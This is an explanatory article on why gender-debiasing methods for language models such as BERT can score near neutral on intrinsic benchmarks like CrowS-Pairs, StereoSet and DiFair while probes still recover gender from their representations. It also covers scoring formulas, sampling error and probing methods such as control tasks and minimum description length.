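# Why debiasing methods that succeed on intrinsic benchmarks can leave gender information in model representations

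## Background: gender in a language model's representations

Gender debiasing is the practice of changing a language model, or the text it learns from, so that the model relies less on gender stereotypes. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Its predictions reproduce patterns in that text, such as the tendency to call a nurse "she" and a programmer "he". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) defines gender bias as a preference or prejudice toward one gender over the other. It mentions the concern that résumé-filtering software might favour men when two applicants differ only in gender.

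A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to produce words or decisions. Debiasing may change the numbers, the output, or both, so it helps to know how a model produces them.

### From words to vectors

A computer can store each word as an arbitrary number, say 212 for "doctor" and 4,071 for "nurse". Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, explains that researchers gave this up because a program could not apply what it learned about one word to a similar word. They switched to vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. A vector that represents a word is called an embedding.

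The simplest way to build one is to count a word's neighbours. Smith does this for "astronomers", "bodies" and "objects" in a short science news story, counting the words that occur within two positions of each. The counts are the vectors, and the angle between two vectors measures how alike the words are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. When the entries are counts, the result ranges from 0, for words that share no neighbours, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. It is about 0.31 for "bodies" and "objects", 0.13 for "astronomers" and "objects", and 0 for "astronomers" and "bodies". On a large body of text, the same calculation can place "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he" because writers use "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he".

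Later methods, of which word2vec is the best known, learn much shorter vectors by adjusting the numbers until they fit the patterns in the text. In these vectors, a word's meaning is spread over all the entries, and a single entry no longer has a meaning that anyone can interpret, so there is usually no entry for gender that a researcher could delete.

Word2vec embeddings are static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) give two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross a road, one because "it was too tired" and the other because "it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but its static vector is the same in both. A contextual embedding is a vector that the model computes anew each time a word occurs. This difference matters for gender because a contextual vector for "nurse" in "The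 nurse forgot his keys" can reflect the word "his", while a static vector cannot.

### Encoders, layers and training

An encoder is a model that turns text into context-dependent vectors, which other software then uses for classification or search. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google; RoBERTa is a later model of the same type. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and, when the input contains two sentences, which one it belongs to.

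The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of the layer below, and a mechanism called attention sets how much each of the other tokens contributes. In BERT, tokens on both sides contribute, so a pronoun late in a sentence can change the vector of a noun at its start. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

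A representation is the vector that encodes a word or text at a given layer of a model. The layer matters because the vectors change from one layer to the next. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences and found them less alike in the upper layers, where context has more influence. To represent a whole passage, BERT places a special marker before the first word and uses the marker's vector in the last layer as a summary of the text.

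All these computations depend on parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, which pretraining sets. The smaller BERT has 110 million of them. To pretrain BERT, Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the model to predict them from their surroundings. For a gap such as "The nurse said that ___ was tired", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the original token. The text needs no hand labeling. If the training text mostly refers to nurses as "she", a model that gives "she" a higher probability here predicts more accurately, so the training objective rewards the association.

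Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to a particular job with a smaller set of labelled examples. The developer adds a classification layer, which converts the summary vector into a probability for each possible answer:

p = softmax(W c)

The vector c summarizes the text, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With 28 possible answers and vectors of 768 numbers, W holds 21,504 weights, very few compared with the encoder's 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the whole model, including the encoder. A developer can also freeze the encoder and train only the classification layer, which leaves the representations unchanged.

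Research on debiasing often distinguishes the encoder from the classification layer. The classification layer can use only the information in the encoder's vector, but its weights may leave some of that information unused. The layer's decisions then don't depend on the unused information, even though the vector still contains it.

### Factual gender and stereotypical associations

Some of the gender information in a vector reflects gender that is explicit in the text. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) calls this factual gender. It can be a grammatical or semantic feature of a word, as in "she" or "girl", or a neutral word can acquire it when a pronoun refers to that word. A stereotypical gender association links a word with no explicit gender, such as "nurse" or "mechanic", to one gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) traces this distinction to linguists,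 who separate lexical gender from social gender and note that social gender varies between cultures and over time.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the difference between factual gender and stereotype with two sentence openings for a model to continue. "The king laughed because" contains factual gender, so continuing with "he" reflects the meaning of "king". If the model also gives "he" a much higher probability than "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", the difference comes from a stereotypical association, since "salesperson" doesn't specify a gender.

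Debiasing normally aims to remove gender associations from gender-neutral words such as "salesperson", and should leave the gender in words such as "king". Models need factual gender information for several tasks. A chatbot has to keep to the pronouns a user has given, and a model that cannot tell women from men cannot answer a question about the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Translation needs this information too, since German has different words for a male doctor and a female doctor. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) therefore requires a model to favour neither gender where a sentence gives no cue, and to clearly favour the right one where it does.

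Factual and stereotypical gender information are hard to separate inside an encoder. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring," a sentence built on a pattern that Limisiewicz and Mareček use, the pronoun indicates a gender and "nurse" suggests the same gender by stereotype. Attention lets both influence the vector for "nurse". First names complicate this further. Veloso and Schütze follow common practice in counting them as factual gender, but acknowledge that guessing gender from a name can be wrong.

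### What "debiased" can mean

Intrinsic benchmarks measure gender bias in the pretrained model itself, using its word probabilities or the distances between its vectors. For example, a benchmark may check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "He is a doctor" than to "She is a doctor". Extrinsic measures look for unequal treatment in a task that the model performs.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, illustrate the extrinsic side with occupation prediction, where the model reads a biography and names the person's profession. One common measure is the gap in true positive rates. For a gender g and an occupation y, the rate is

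TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation = y | gender = g, true occupation = y)

and the gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men. To take invented numbers, a system that recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons but only 70 of 100 female surgeons has a gap of minus 10 percentage points for that occupation. Another approach, which Sun and colleagues describe, changes only the gendered words in an input, "he" to "she" and so on, and checks whether the system performs equally well on both versions.

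Researchers use the term "intrinsic" differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, use "intrinsic benchmarks" for tests of a model's word predictions and report probe results alongside them. Orgad and colleagues also apply "intrinsic" to probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property such as gender from frozen representations. The narrower usage is more helpful here because word probabilities are a model's output, whereas a probe works on its internal representations.

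A claim that a model is "debiased" can mean three things. The model may score near neutral on an intrinsic benchmark, assigning the higher probability to stereotyped sentences about as often as to anti-stereotyped ones. A system built on the model may treat women and men equally in some task. Or the model's vectors may hold no gender information, so that no probe can predict gender from them better than chance.

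One of these claims can be true when another is false. A neutral benchmark score is weak evidence of equal treatment in a task, because fine-tuning changes the encoder and adds a classification layer that the benchmark did not test. A system can treat women and men equally in one task even if its vectors contain a lot of gender information, as long as the classification layer ignores it. Removing all gender information from the vectors would give a much stronger guarantee, because no later system could use gender from them. Error rates for women and men could still differ, because the two groups are not equally common in every occupation. The vectors would also lose information about factual gender, and whether that is desirable is disputed.

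Gender information in a model's vectors can matter even when the model's decisions are fair. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give search as an example. Many systems compare an encoder's vectors directly to find documents that a chatbot can draw on or résumés that suit a vacancy. These systems don't pass the vectors through a trained classification layer, so gender information in the vectors can affect which résumés come up.

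### The Bias in Bios dataset

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one collection of online biographies, *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) assembled it from sixteen crawls, dated 2014 to 2018, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most frequent occupations, and removed duplicates. The original collection has 397,340 biographies, and the version that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar use has 396,347. The biographies are short, with a median of 72 tokens. The occupations are very uneven in size, with 118,400 professors but only 1,406 rappers in the original collection.

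Each biography has an occupation label and a gender label. The occupation comes from the opening sentence, which De-Arteaga and colleagues removed so that a model has to infer "nurse" from the rest of the text, for example from a mention of patient support. The gender label, female or male, comes from the pronouns. With both labels on the same texts, researchers can fine-tune a model to predict occupations, compare its errors for women and men, and train a probe to predict gender from the same vectors the model used.

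De-Arteaga and colleagues also defined a "scrubbed" version of the biographies, without first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". A probe that recovers gender from an ordinary biography may have found only factual gender, which a word like "she" states directly. After scrubbing, the probe has to rely on the remaining clues, some of which, like "husband" or "mother", can still be quite explicit.

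De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people who write about themselves online are not a representative sample of the workforce, and that the subjects in their dataset may not have written their own biographies. They also call the binary gender label a simplification that erases people who do not fit it, and Orgad and colleagues call the same restriction a major limitation of their own work. Nearly all research in this area treats gender as binary and studies only English. However, one of the test sets that Sun and colleagues review includes gender-neutral pronouns, and Limisiewicz and colleagues extend their method to translation from English into languages such as German and Czech.

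Debiasing can bring a model's benchmark scores close to neutral. A probe can still read gender from the same model's vectors.

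## How intrinsic benchmarks score gender bias

The intrinsic benchmarks CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and DiFair are collections of English sentences for scoring word probabilities, while WEAT, SEAT and CEAT compare vectors. Each score is an average over many words or sentences, so models that behave very differently can have the same score.

### CrowS-Pairs

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 sentence pairs about nine kinds of stereotype, including 262 pairs about gender. For each pair, a crowdworker in the United States wrote a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that identify the group. One sentence calls a discovery surprising for a "female astrophysicist", and its partner has "male" instead. Five other workers judged each pair, and about a quarter of the original 2,000 failed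 the checks.

To score a sentence S, split its tokens into the modified ones, M, which differ between the two sentences ("female"), and the unmodified ones, U, which both sentences share. Hide one shared token, record the log of the probability that the model gives to the original token in that gap, put the token back and move on to the next. The score is the sum:

score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | U without uᵢ, M)

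This sum is a pseudo-log-likelihood. It resembles the log probability of the whole sentence, except that the model predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides of it. The procedure never hides the modified tokens, because some are more common than others. A model may assign "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" only because "John" occurs more often in its training text. Predicting the rest of the sentence from the name reduces that effect.

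The benchmark score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence has the higher sum. In a model that had not learned the stereotypes, each sentence would have the higher sum about equally often, so the ideal score is 50. On the gender pairs, Nangia and colleagues measured 58.0 for the smaller version of BERT, 57.3 for the larger version of RoBERTa and 64.9 for ALBERT, a related encoder.

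The percentage ignores the size of each preference, so sums of −20.0 and −20.1 count the same as sums of −20 and −30. Nangia and colleagues therefore also computed a confidence for each pair, 1 − score(S)/score(S′), where S is the sentence with the higher sum. The confidence is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. By their definition, an unbiased model has a percentage of 50 and confidence values clustered tightly around 0. A paper that reports only the percentage doesn't show whether a model meets the second condition.

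### StereoSet

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and varies what the sentence says about it. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (stereotype), "determined" (anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). For a model such as BERT, scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options in the gap. Other items offer three possible next sentences instead of three words. The full set has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion.

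Nadeem and colleagues compute two percentages. The language modelling score (lms) is how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and its ideal is 100. The stereotype score (ss) is how often the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and its ideal is 50. They calculate both for each target term, such as "mother", and then average over the terms. A third number, the idealized CAT score or ICAT, combines them:

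ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A perfect model has an ICAT of 100, a model that always chooses the stereotype scores 0, and a model that chooses at random scores 50. ICAT includes language ability because random choices also give the ideal stereotype score of 50. However, combining the two measures means that fluency can outweigh stereotyping. In the original results, the smaller RoBERTa had an almost ideal stereotype score of 50.5 but an ICAT of only 67.5, because its language modelling score was 68.2. The smallest GPT-2, a model that generates text from left to right, was more stereotyped at 56.4 but more fluent at 83.6, and its ICAT was 73.0. Papers differ in which number they report as the StereoSet score. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report ICAT, where higher is better, while many others report the stereotype score.

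An even balance is not always sensible. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of a chef whose food is described as either "delicious" or "disgusting". Their scoring counts a preference for "delicious" as stereotyping, which they admit could be a problem.

### How preferences cancel

Nadeem and colleagues note that a stereotype score of 50 has two interpretations: the model may prefer neither option, or it may prefer equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Suppose a test has ten sentences with a gap for a pronoun. In five, about nurses and secretaries, "she" is the stereotyped choice; in the other five, about pilots and surgeons, it is "he". Two invented models both lean towards "she" in every sentence:

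| | P("she") | P("he") | Stereotyped choices | Score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.49 | 5 of 10 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 of 10 | 50 | 0.90 |

Model A gives "he" and "she" nearly equal probability. Model B almost always gives "she" the higher probability, so its anti-stereotypical choices for pilots and surgeons offset its stereotypical choices for nurses and secretaries. Both models get the same percentage because the score counts only which option has the higher probability.

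DiFair avoids this cancellation by averaging absolute differences. Zakizadeh and colleagues built it from 2,506 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia and partly from Reddit, and an annotator hid one gendered word in each. In 1,522 of them nothing else indicates a gender, and in the remaining 984 something does. For each sentence, the scorer takes the probability of the likeliest masculine word and of the likeliest feminine word, and averages the gap:

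D = (1/N) Σₙ |Pₙ(masculine) − Pₙ(feminine)|

The gender-neutral score, GNS, is 1 − D on the sentences without cues. The gender-specific score, GSS, is D on the sentences with cues, where a model should have a clear preference. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2 × GNS × GSS / (GNS + GSS), which is low if either part is low. The smaller BERT has a GNS of about 64% and a GSS of about 58%, for an overall score of 61%. A human annotator reached 94%. In the example above, the GNS would be 98% for Model A and 10% for Model B.

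A model can get a high GNS by giving every gendered word a tiny probability, because the gaps between those probabilities are then tiny too. Checking factual gender with the gender-specific sentences exposes this failure. Zakizadeh and colleagues saw it in DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with a GNS of about 94% but a GSS of 30%. Its first choice for the blank in the gender-specific sentences was a gendered word, male or female, 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. Debiasing had a similar effect, raising GNS and lowering GSS in 12 of the 15 debiased models in their main comparison.

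GSS also takes an absolute value, so a confident preference for the wrong gender raises the score as much as one for the right gender. Zakizadeh and colleagues conclude that debiasing damages the factual gender information in a model's representations, but GSS measures word probabilities. A debiased model may express gender less confidently while its vectors still contain gender information.

### WEAT, SEAT and CEAT

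The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses vectors directly. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. The association of one target word w is its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

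s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The effect size compares the two target sets, as *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) sets out:

d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / SD over w in X ∪ Y of s(w, A, B)

SD is the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words. A positive d here means that, on average, career words lie closer to the male words than family words do, and 0 means no difference.

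Dividing by the standard deviation makes d hard to interpret as an amount of bias. If every association became ten times stronger, the numerator and denominator would both grow tenfold and d would stay the same. Associations can also cancel within a set. Suppose two career words have associations of 0.3 and −0.3, and two family words have the same values. Both averages are 0, so d is 0, even though each word leans towards a gender. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives a general proof that WEAT can report no bias in such cases.

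WEAT suits static embeddings. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), puts words into simple templates such as "This is a ..." and applies WEAT's formula to the resulting sentence vectors. The paper concludes that its results may not extend beyond the particular words and sentences tested, and that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for sentence encoders.

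Later results support that caution. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) ran six gender versions of SEAT on BERT and GPT-2. BERT's effect sizes ranged from −0.124 to 0.937, while none of GPT-2's were statistically significant. StereoSet reversed the ranking, with a higher gender stereotype score for GPT-2 (62.65) than for BERT (60.28).

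The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses natural text instead of templates. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) describes how CEAT collects each word's vectors from random Reddit sentences, then samples one vector per word and computes an effect size, repeating the sampling and calculation 10,000 times by default. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) treats the results as an approximate distribution of effect sizes, from which researchers estimate the overall magnitude of bias. CEAT covers many more contexts than a template does, but each effect size still compares group averages, so opposing associations can still cancel out.

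### What equal probabilities leave open

Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" exactly equal probabilities in every test sentence, with nothing cancelling. Its vectors could still contain gender. Let h be the vector from which the model computes the probabilities for a gap. The output layer has a weight vector w and a constant b for each word, and

log P(he) − log P(she) = (w_he − w_she) · h + (b_he − b_she)

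Equal probabilities require the right-hand side to be zero. This is one linear condition on a vector of 768 numbers, so the vector can still vary freely in 767 dimensions. In a toy model, each vector has two numbers, the output weights for "he" and "she" differ only in the first number, and the constants are equal. The vector (0, 2) could encode a text about a woman and (0, −2) a text about a man. Both give "he" and "she" equal probabilities, but a new classifier could identify the gender perfectly from the sign of the second number.

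The test also covers only the vectors at the gaps in its own sentences, so a model can do well on it and still encode gender in the vectors of other words or texts, such as a biography that says "she" in every line. A perfect DiFair score even requires the model to keep some gender information, because it has to carry the gender of "king" to the gap to choose "he" after a sentence about a king.

Small changes in context can also alter a model's preferences. Zakizadeh and colleagues varied the dates in their sentences and found that most models favoured one gender more strongly when the dates were further in the past. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) reduced BERT's score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08 on a measure of word probabilities in sentences about professions. The lower score is close to equality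 for those sentences, but assuming the same for other contexts is an extrapolation.

Self-Debias, one of the five methods that Meade and colleagues compared, is the clearest real example of a method that lowers a bias score without changing the model's parameters or vectors. It uses a prompt to identify words the model would favour in a discriminatory text, then lowers their probabilities in the output. On the CrowS-Pairs gender subset, Self-Debias moved BERT from 57.25 to 52.29, the same score as SentenceDebias, which does alter the vectors. A probe trained on BERT's vectors would give the same result before and after Self-Debias because the vectors are unchanged.

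### Sampling error

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of sentences. If the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs are treated as independent draws from a larger population of possible pairs, a score near 50 has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/262) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is roughly 6 points either side. One pair is worth 0.38 points.

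Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report that the smaller BERT scored 58.02 before debiasing and 51.15 after counterfactual data augmentation (further training on text with the gendered words swapped). It made 152 stereotyped choices out of 262 before debiasing and 134 after, a net drop of 18. The interval around 51.15 runs from about 45 to 57, so the debiased model could have no average preference or a moderate one in either direction.

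Both models answered the same pairs, so whether the fall could be chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which papers rarely report. If 18 answers moved away from the stereotype and none moved towards it, the net change is 18/√18, or about 4.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the fall is not chance. If 60 moved away and 42 moved towards it, the net change is still 18 answers, but that is only 18/√102, or about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

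Scores on smaller subsets are noisier. CrowS-Pairs has 105 religion pairs, and Meade and colleagues found that one debiasing method lowered GPT-2's score on them by 27.62 points, from 62.86 to 35.24. They suspect the dataset's small size explains the large change. They also cite evidence that scores change when researchers pretrain the same kind of model again, variation that the standard error doesn't include.

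### The audit of 2021 and the case for relative comparison

Adding more pairs would reduce sampling error but would not fix defects in the pairs. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined what four benchmarks are supposed to measure and whether their sentences measure it. They listed pitfalls and checked random samples of 100 tests from each large dataset. Only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample was free of every pitfall, as were 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-gap items and 0% of its next-sentence items. Ignoring basic faults such as spelling and grammar raised these figures only to 7%, 10% and 9%.

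"Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a StereoSet item that is supposed to concern race but opens with a remark about salmon. Another item asks whether a mother is "caring" or "mean", but the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers. StereoSet cannot test that belief because it varies the attribute and never the parent. Blodgett and colleagues also object to the target score of 50 in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. No explanation is given for why an unbiased model should choose the stereotype half the time, and the pairs in neither benchmark are balanced so that a score of 50 would indicate no bias. Neither benchmark includes a test for statistical significance.

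These percentages come from a strict standard, under which Blodgett and colleagues rejected a pair for any of some two dozen faults. A pair with a fault may still carry some information. When Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to recheck 100 examples from each dataset, the workers judged whether each pair contained a recognisable stereotype, and accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet examples. Blodgett and colleagues also sampled all categories together, so their figures don't give the share of sound pairs for gender alone.

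Meade and colleagues compared the five methods on SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and reached a similar conclusion. Counterfactual data augmentation slightly improved BERT's gender scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but worsened its average SEAT effect size from 0.620 to 0.722. Several methods also made models worse at predicting text, which can push a stereotype score towards 50 by making the model's choices more random. Meade and colleagues describe the benchmarks as having only positive predictive power, meaning that a bad score can reveal bias but a score of 50 cannot rule it out.

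Nangia and colleagues warned from the start against using a low CrowS-Pairs score to call a model free of bias, but argued that the score can still indicate progress. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) argues similarly that WEAT can confirm a bias but cannot measure its size. On this view, large differences between effect sizes are still informative. The argument is reasonable for comparing one model before and after debiasing, because both versions are tested on the same faulty sentences. It holds if the scoring rule stays the same, the model keeps its language ability and the change is larger than the noise. Even then, the comparison only describes the model's behaviour on that test.

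Continuity with earlier work is another reason to keep using the benchmarks. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge the extensive criticism of StereoSet but use it in their 2026 study because earlier work on the same technique did. The subset they use has 104 gender examples, so the score has a standard error of about 5 points if each example counts equally.

Other recent papers make stronger claims from the same scores. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) presents a score of 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as "no bias", although it also tests some models on tasks such as Bias in Bios. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make similar word predictions when only the demographic term in a prompt changes. The paper supports its claim of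 effective debiasing with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and SEAT, and reports that BERT's CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 58.01 to 50.00.

Five of the rival methods in Lan and colleagues' comparison have the same CrowS-Pairs gender scores as in Meade and colleagues' survey. The survey did not use the benchmark's original scoring rule. It hid the words that differ between the two sentences in each pair and compared their probabilities, and BERT scored 57.25 before debiasing. Lan and colleagues' table may therefore mix two scoring rules. The next-best method in the table scores 50.31, and its gap to the best method is smaller than the effect of one sentence pair on the score.

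## How a probe measures gender information

A gender probe takes a vector as input and outputs the probability that the text is about a woman. To train one on Bias in Bios, a researcher runs each biography through the encoder, saves the summary vector h, and pairs it with the biography's gender label. The simplest probe is linear:

P(female | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, a total of 769 numbers for a 768-dimensional vector, while the encoder stays frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on biographies it was not trained on. If it predicts their gender well, the vectors must contain gender information, because the probe has no other input. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a more powerful probe, with one or more layers of hidden units between the vector and the answer, and can detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

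A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what an encoder has learned. Most of the evidence for this comes from part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

### Untrained networks and random labels

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to tag words using vectors from several trained networks and one whose parameters were still random. With all the labelled data available, tagging accuracy for the untrained network was only 3 percentage points below that for the best trained one. The untrained network had learned nothing about grammar, but its vectors still depended on the words in the sentence, so a probe could memorise which words go with which tags. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, leaving far fewer examples to memorise, the untrained network did worse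 than every trained one and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Probes also identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network's vectors than from any trained network's, which supports the same explanation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag from the 45 in the real task and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The encoder cannot have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a contextual model slightly older than BERT:

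| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the tag.

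*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy, but their logic can be disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags even though the paper's other tests suggested that the probe was highly selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. A random tag depends only on the word, so a vector that identifies the word also contains the information needed to find its tag.

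Control tasks are also hard to transfer to biographies. Each biography occurs only once, so a random label for one does not help predict the label of another, and every probe would score about 50% on new texts. Memorisation is a greater risk when the same few words recur. Orgad and colleagues faced this problem when they probed the vectors of profession words for the gender stereotypically associated with each profession. They ordered the data so that new professions kept appearing as the training set grew, and they always tested the probe on professions that were not in its training data.

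Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds information in the vectors and one that learns the task. They argue that if a probe can learn to predict a label from the vectors, then the vectors contain information about that label, and that the best probe is the most accurate one. They also prove that BERT's vectors cannot contain more information about a label than the original sentence does. A biography that says "she" already reveals the person's gender, and any encoder that gives different texts different vectors, even an untrained one, preserves that information. The presence of information therefore does little to distinguish encoders. It is more useful to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease of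 extraction.

### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Their method relies on a standard result from information theory, summarised in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), that any probability distribution defines a code in which an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If a probe gives the correct gender a probability of 0.5, the label takes 1 bit. At 0.9 it takes 0.15 bits, and at 0.1 it takes 3.3 bits. This measure therefore penalises confident mistakes more heavily than uncertain ones, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally.

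Voita and Titov imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With two genders and no probe, each label costs 1 bit. A trained probe would make the labels cheaper, but Bob doesn't have it, and sending its weights would cost bits too. In the online code, Alice and Bob solve this by training identical probes as the labels arrive:

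1. They agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, and divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block at the full price of 1 bit each.
3. Both train a probe on that block. The data and the seed are the same, so the two probes are identical.
4. Alice encodes the second block using her probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, use it for the next block, and continue until Bob has every label.

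The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs from i = 1 to the second-to-last block. In practice, the researcher doesn't send any data, but trains the probes on growing portions of it and adds up each probe's loss on the next block.

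Compression compares this total with the uniform code, which treats all labels as equally likely and makes no use of the vectors. For n labels,

C = L_unif / L_online = n log₂ K / L_online

Take an invented example with 1,000 gender labels and two encoders:

| Labels | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder A, total | Encoder B, bits per label | Encoder B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
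| Next 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Last 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | | 270 | | 390 |

Compression is 1,000/270 = 3.70 for encoder A and 1,000/390 = 2.56 for encoder B. By the last block, both probes typically give the correct gender a probability of about 0.93, so the finished probes would score equally well on a test. But encoder B's probe needed more examples to get there, which means gender is less extractable from encoder B.

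### The test on parts of speech

To compare description length with accuracy, Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task on ELMo. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about 950,000 labelled words. Each cell gives the result for real tags first and random tags second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
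| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 29.5 / 16.87 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 53.06 / 9.89 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 44.3 / 7.11 |

On layer 2, accuracy was 97.3% for real tags and 89.4% for random ones. The random tags took six times as many bits to encode, and their compression was 7.11, compared with 44.3 for the real tags. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but they still took almost twice as many bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy gave the wrong result for eight, but code length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

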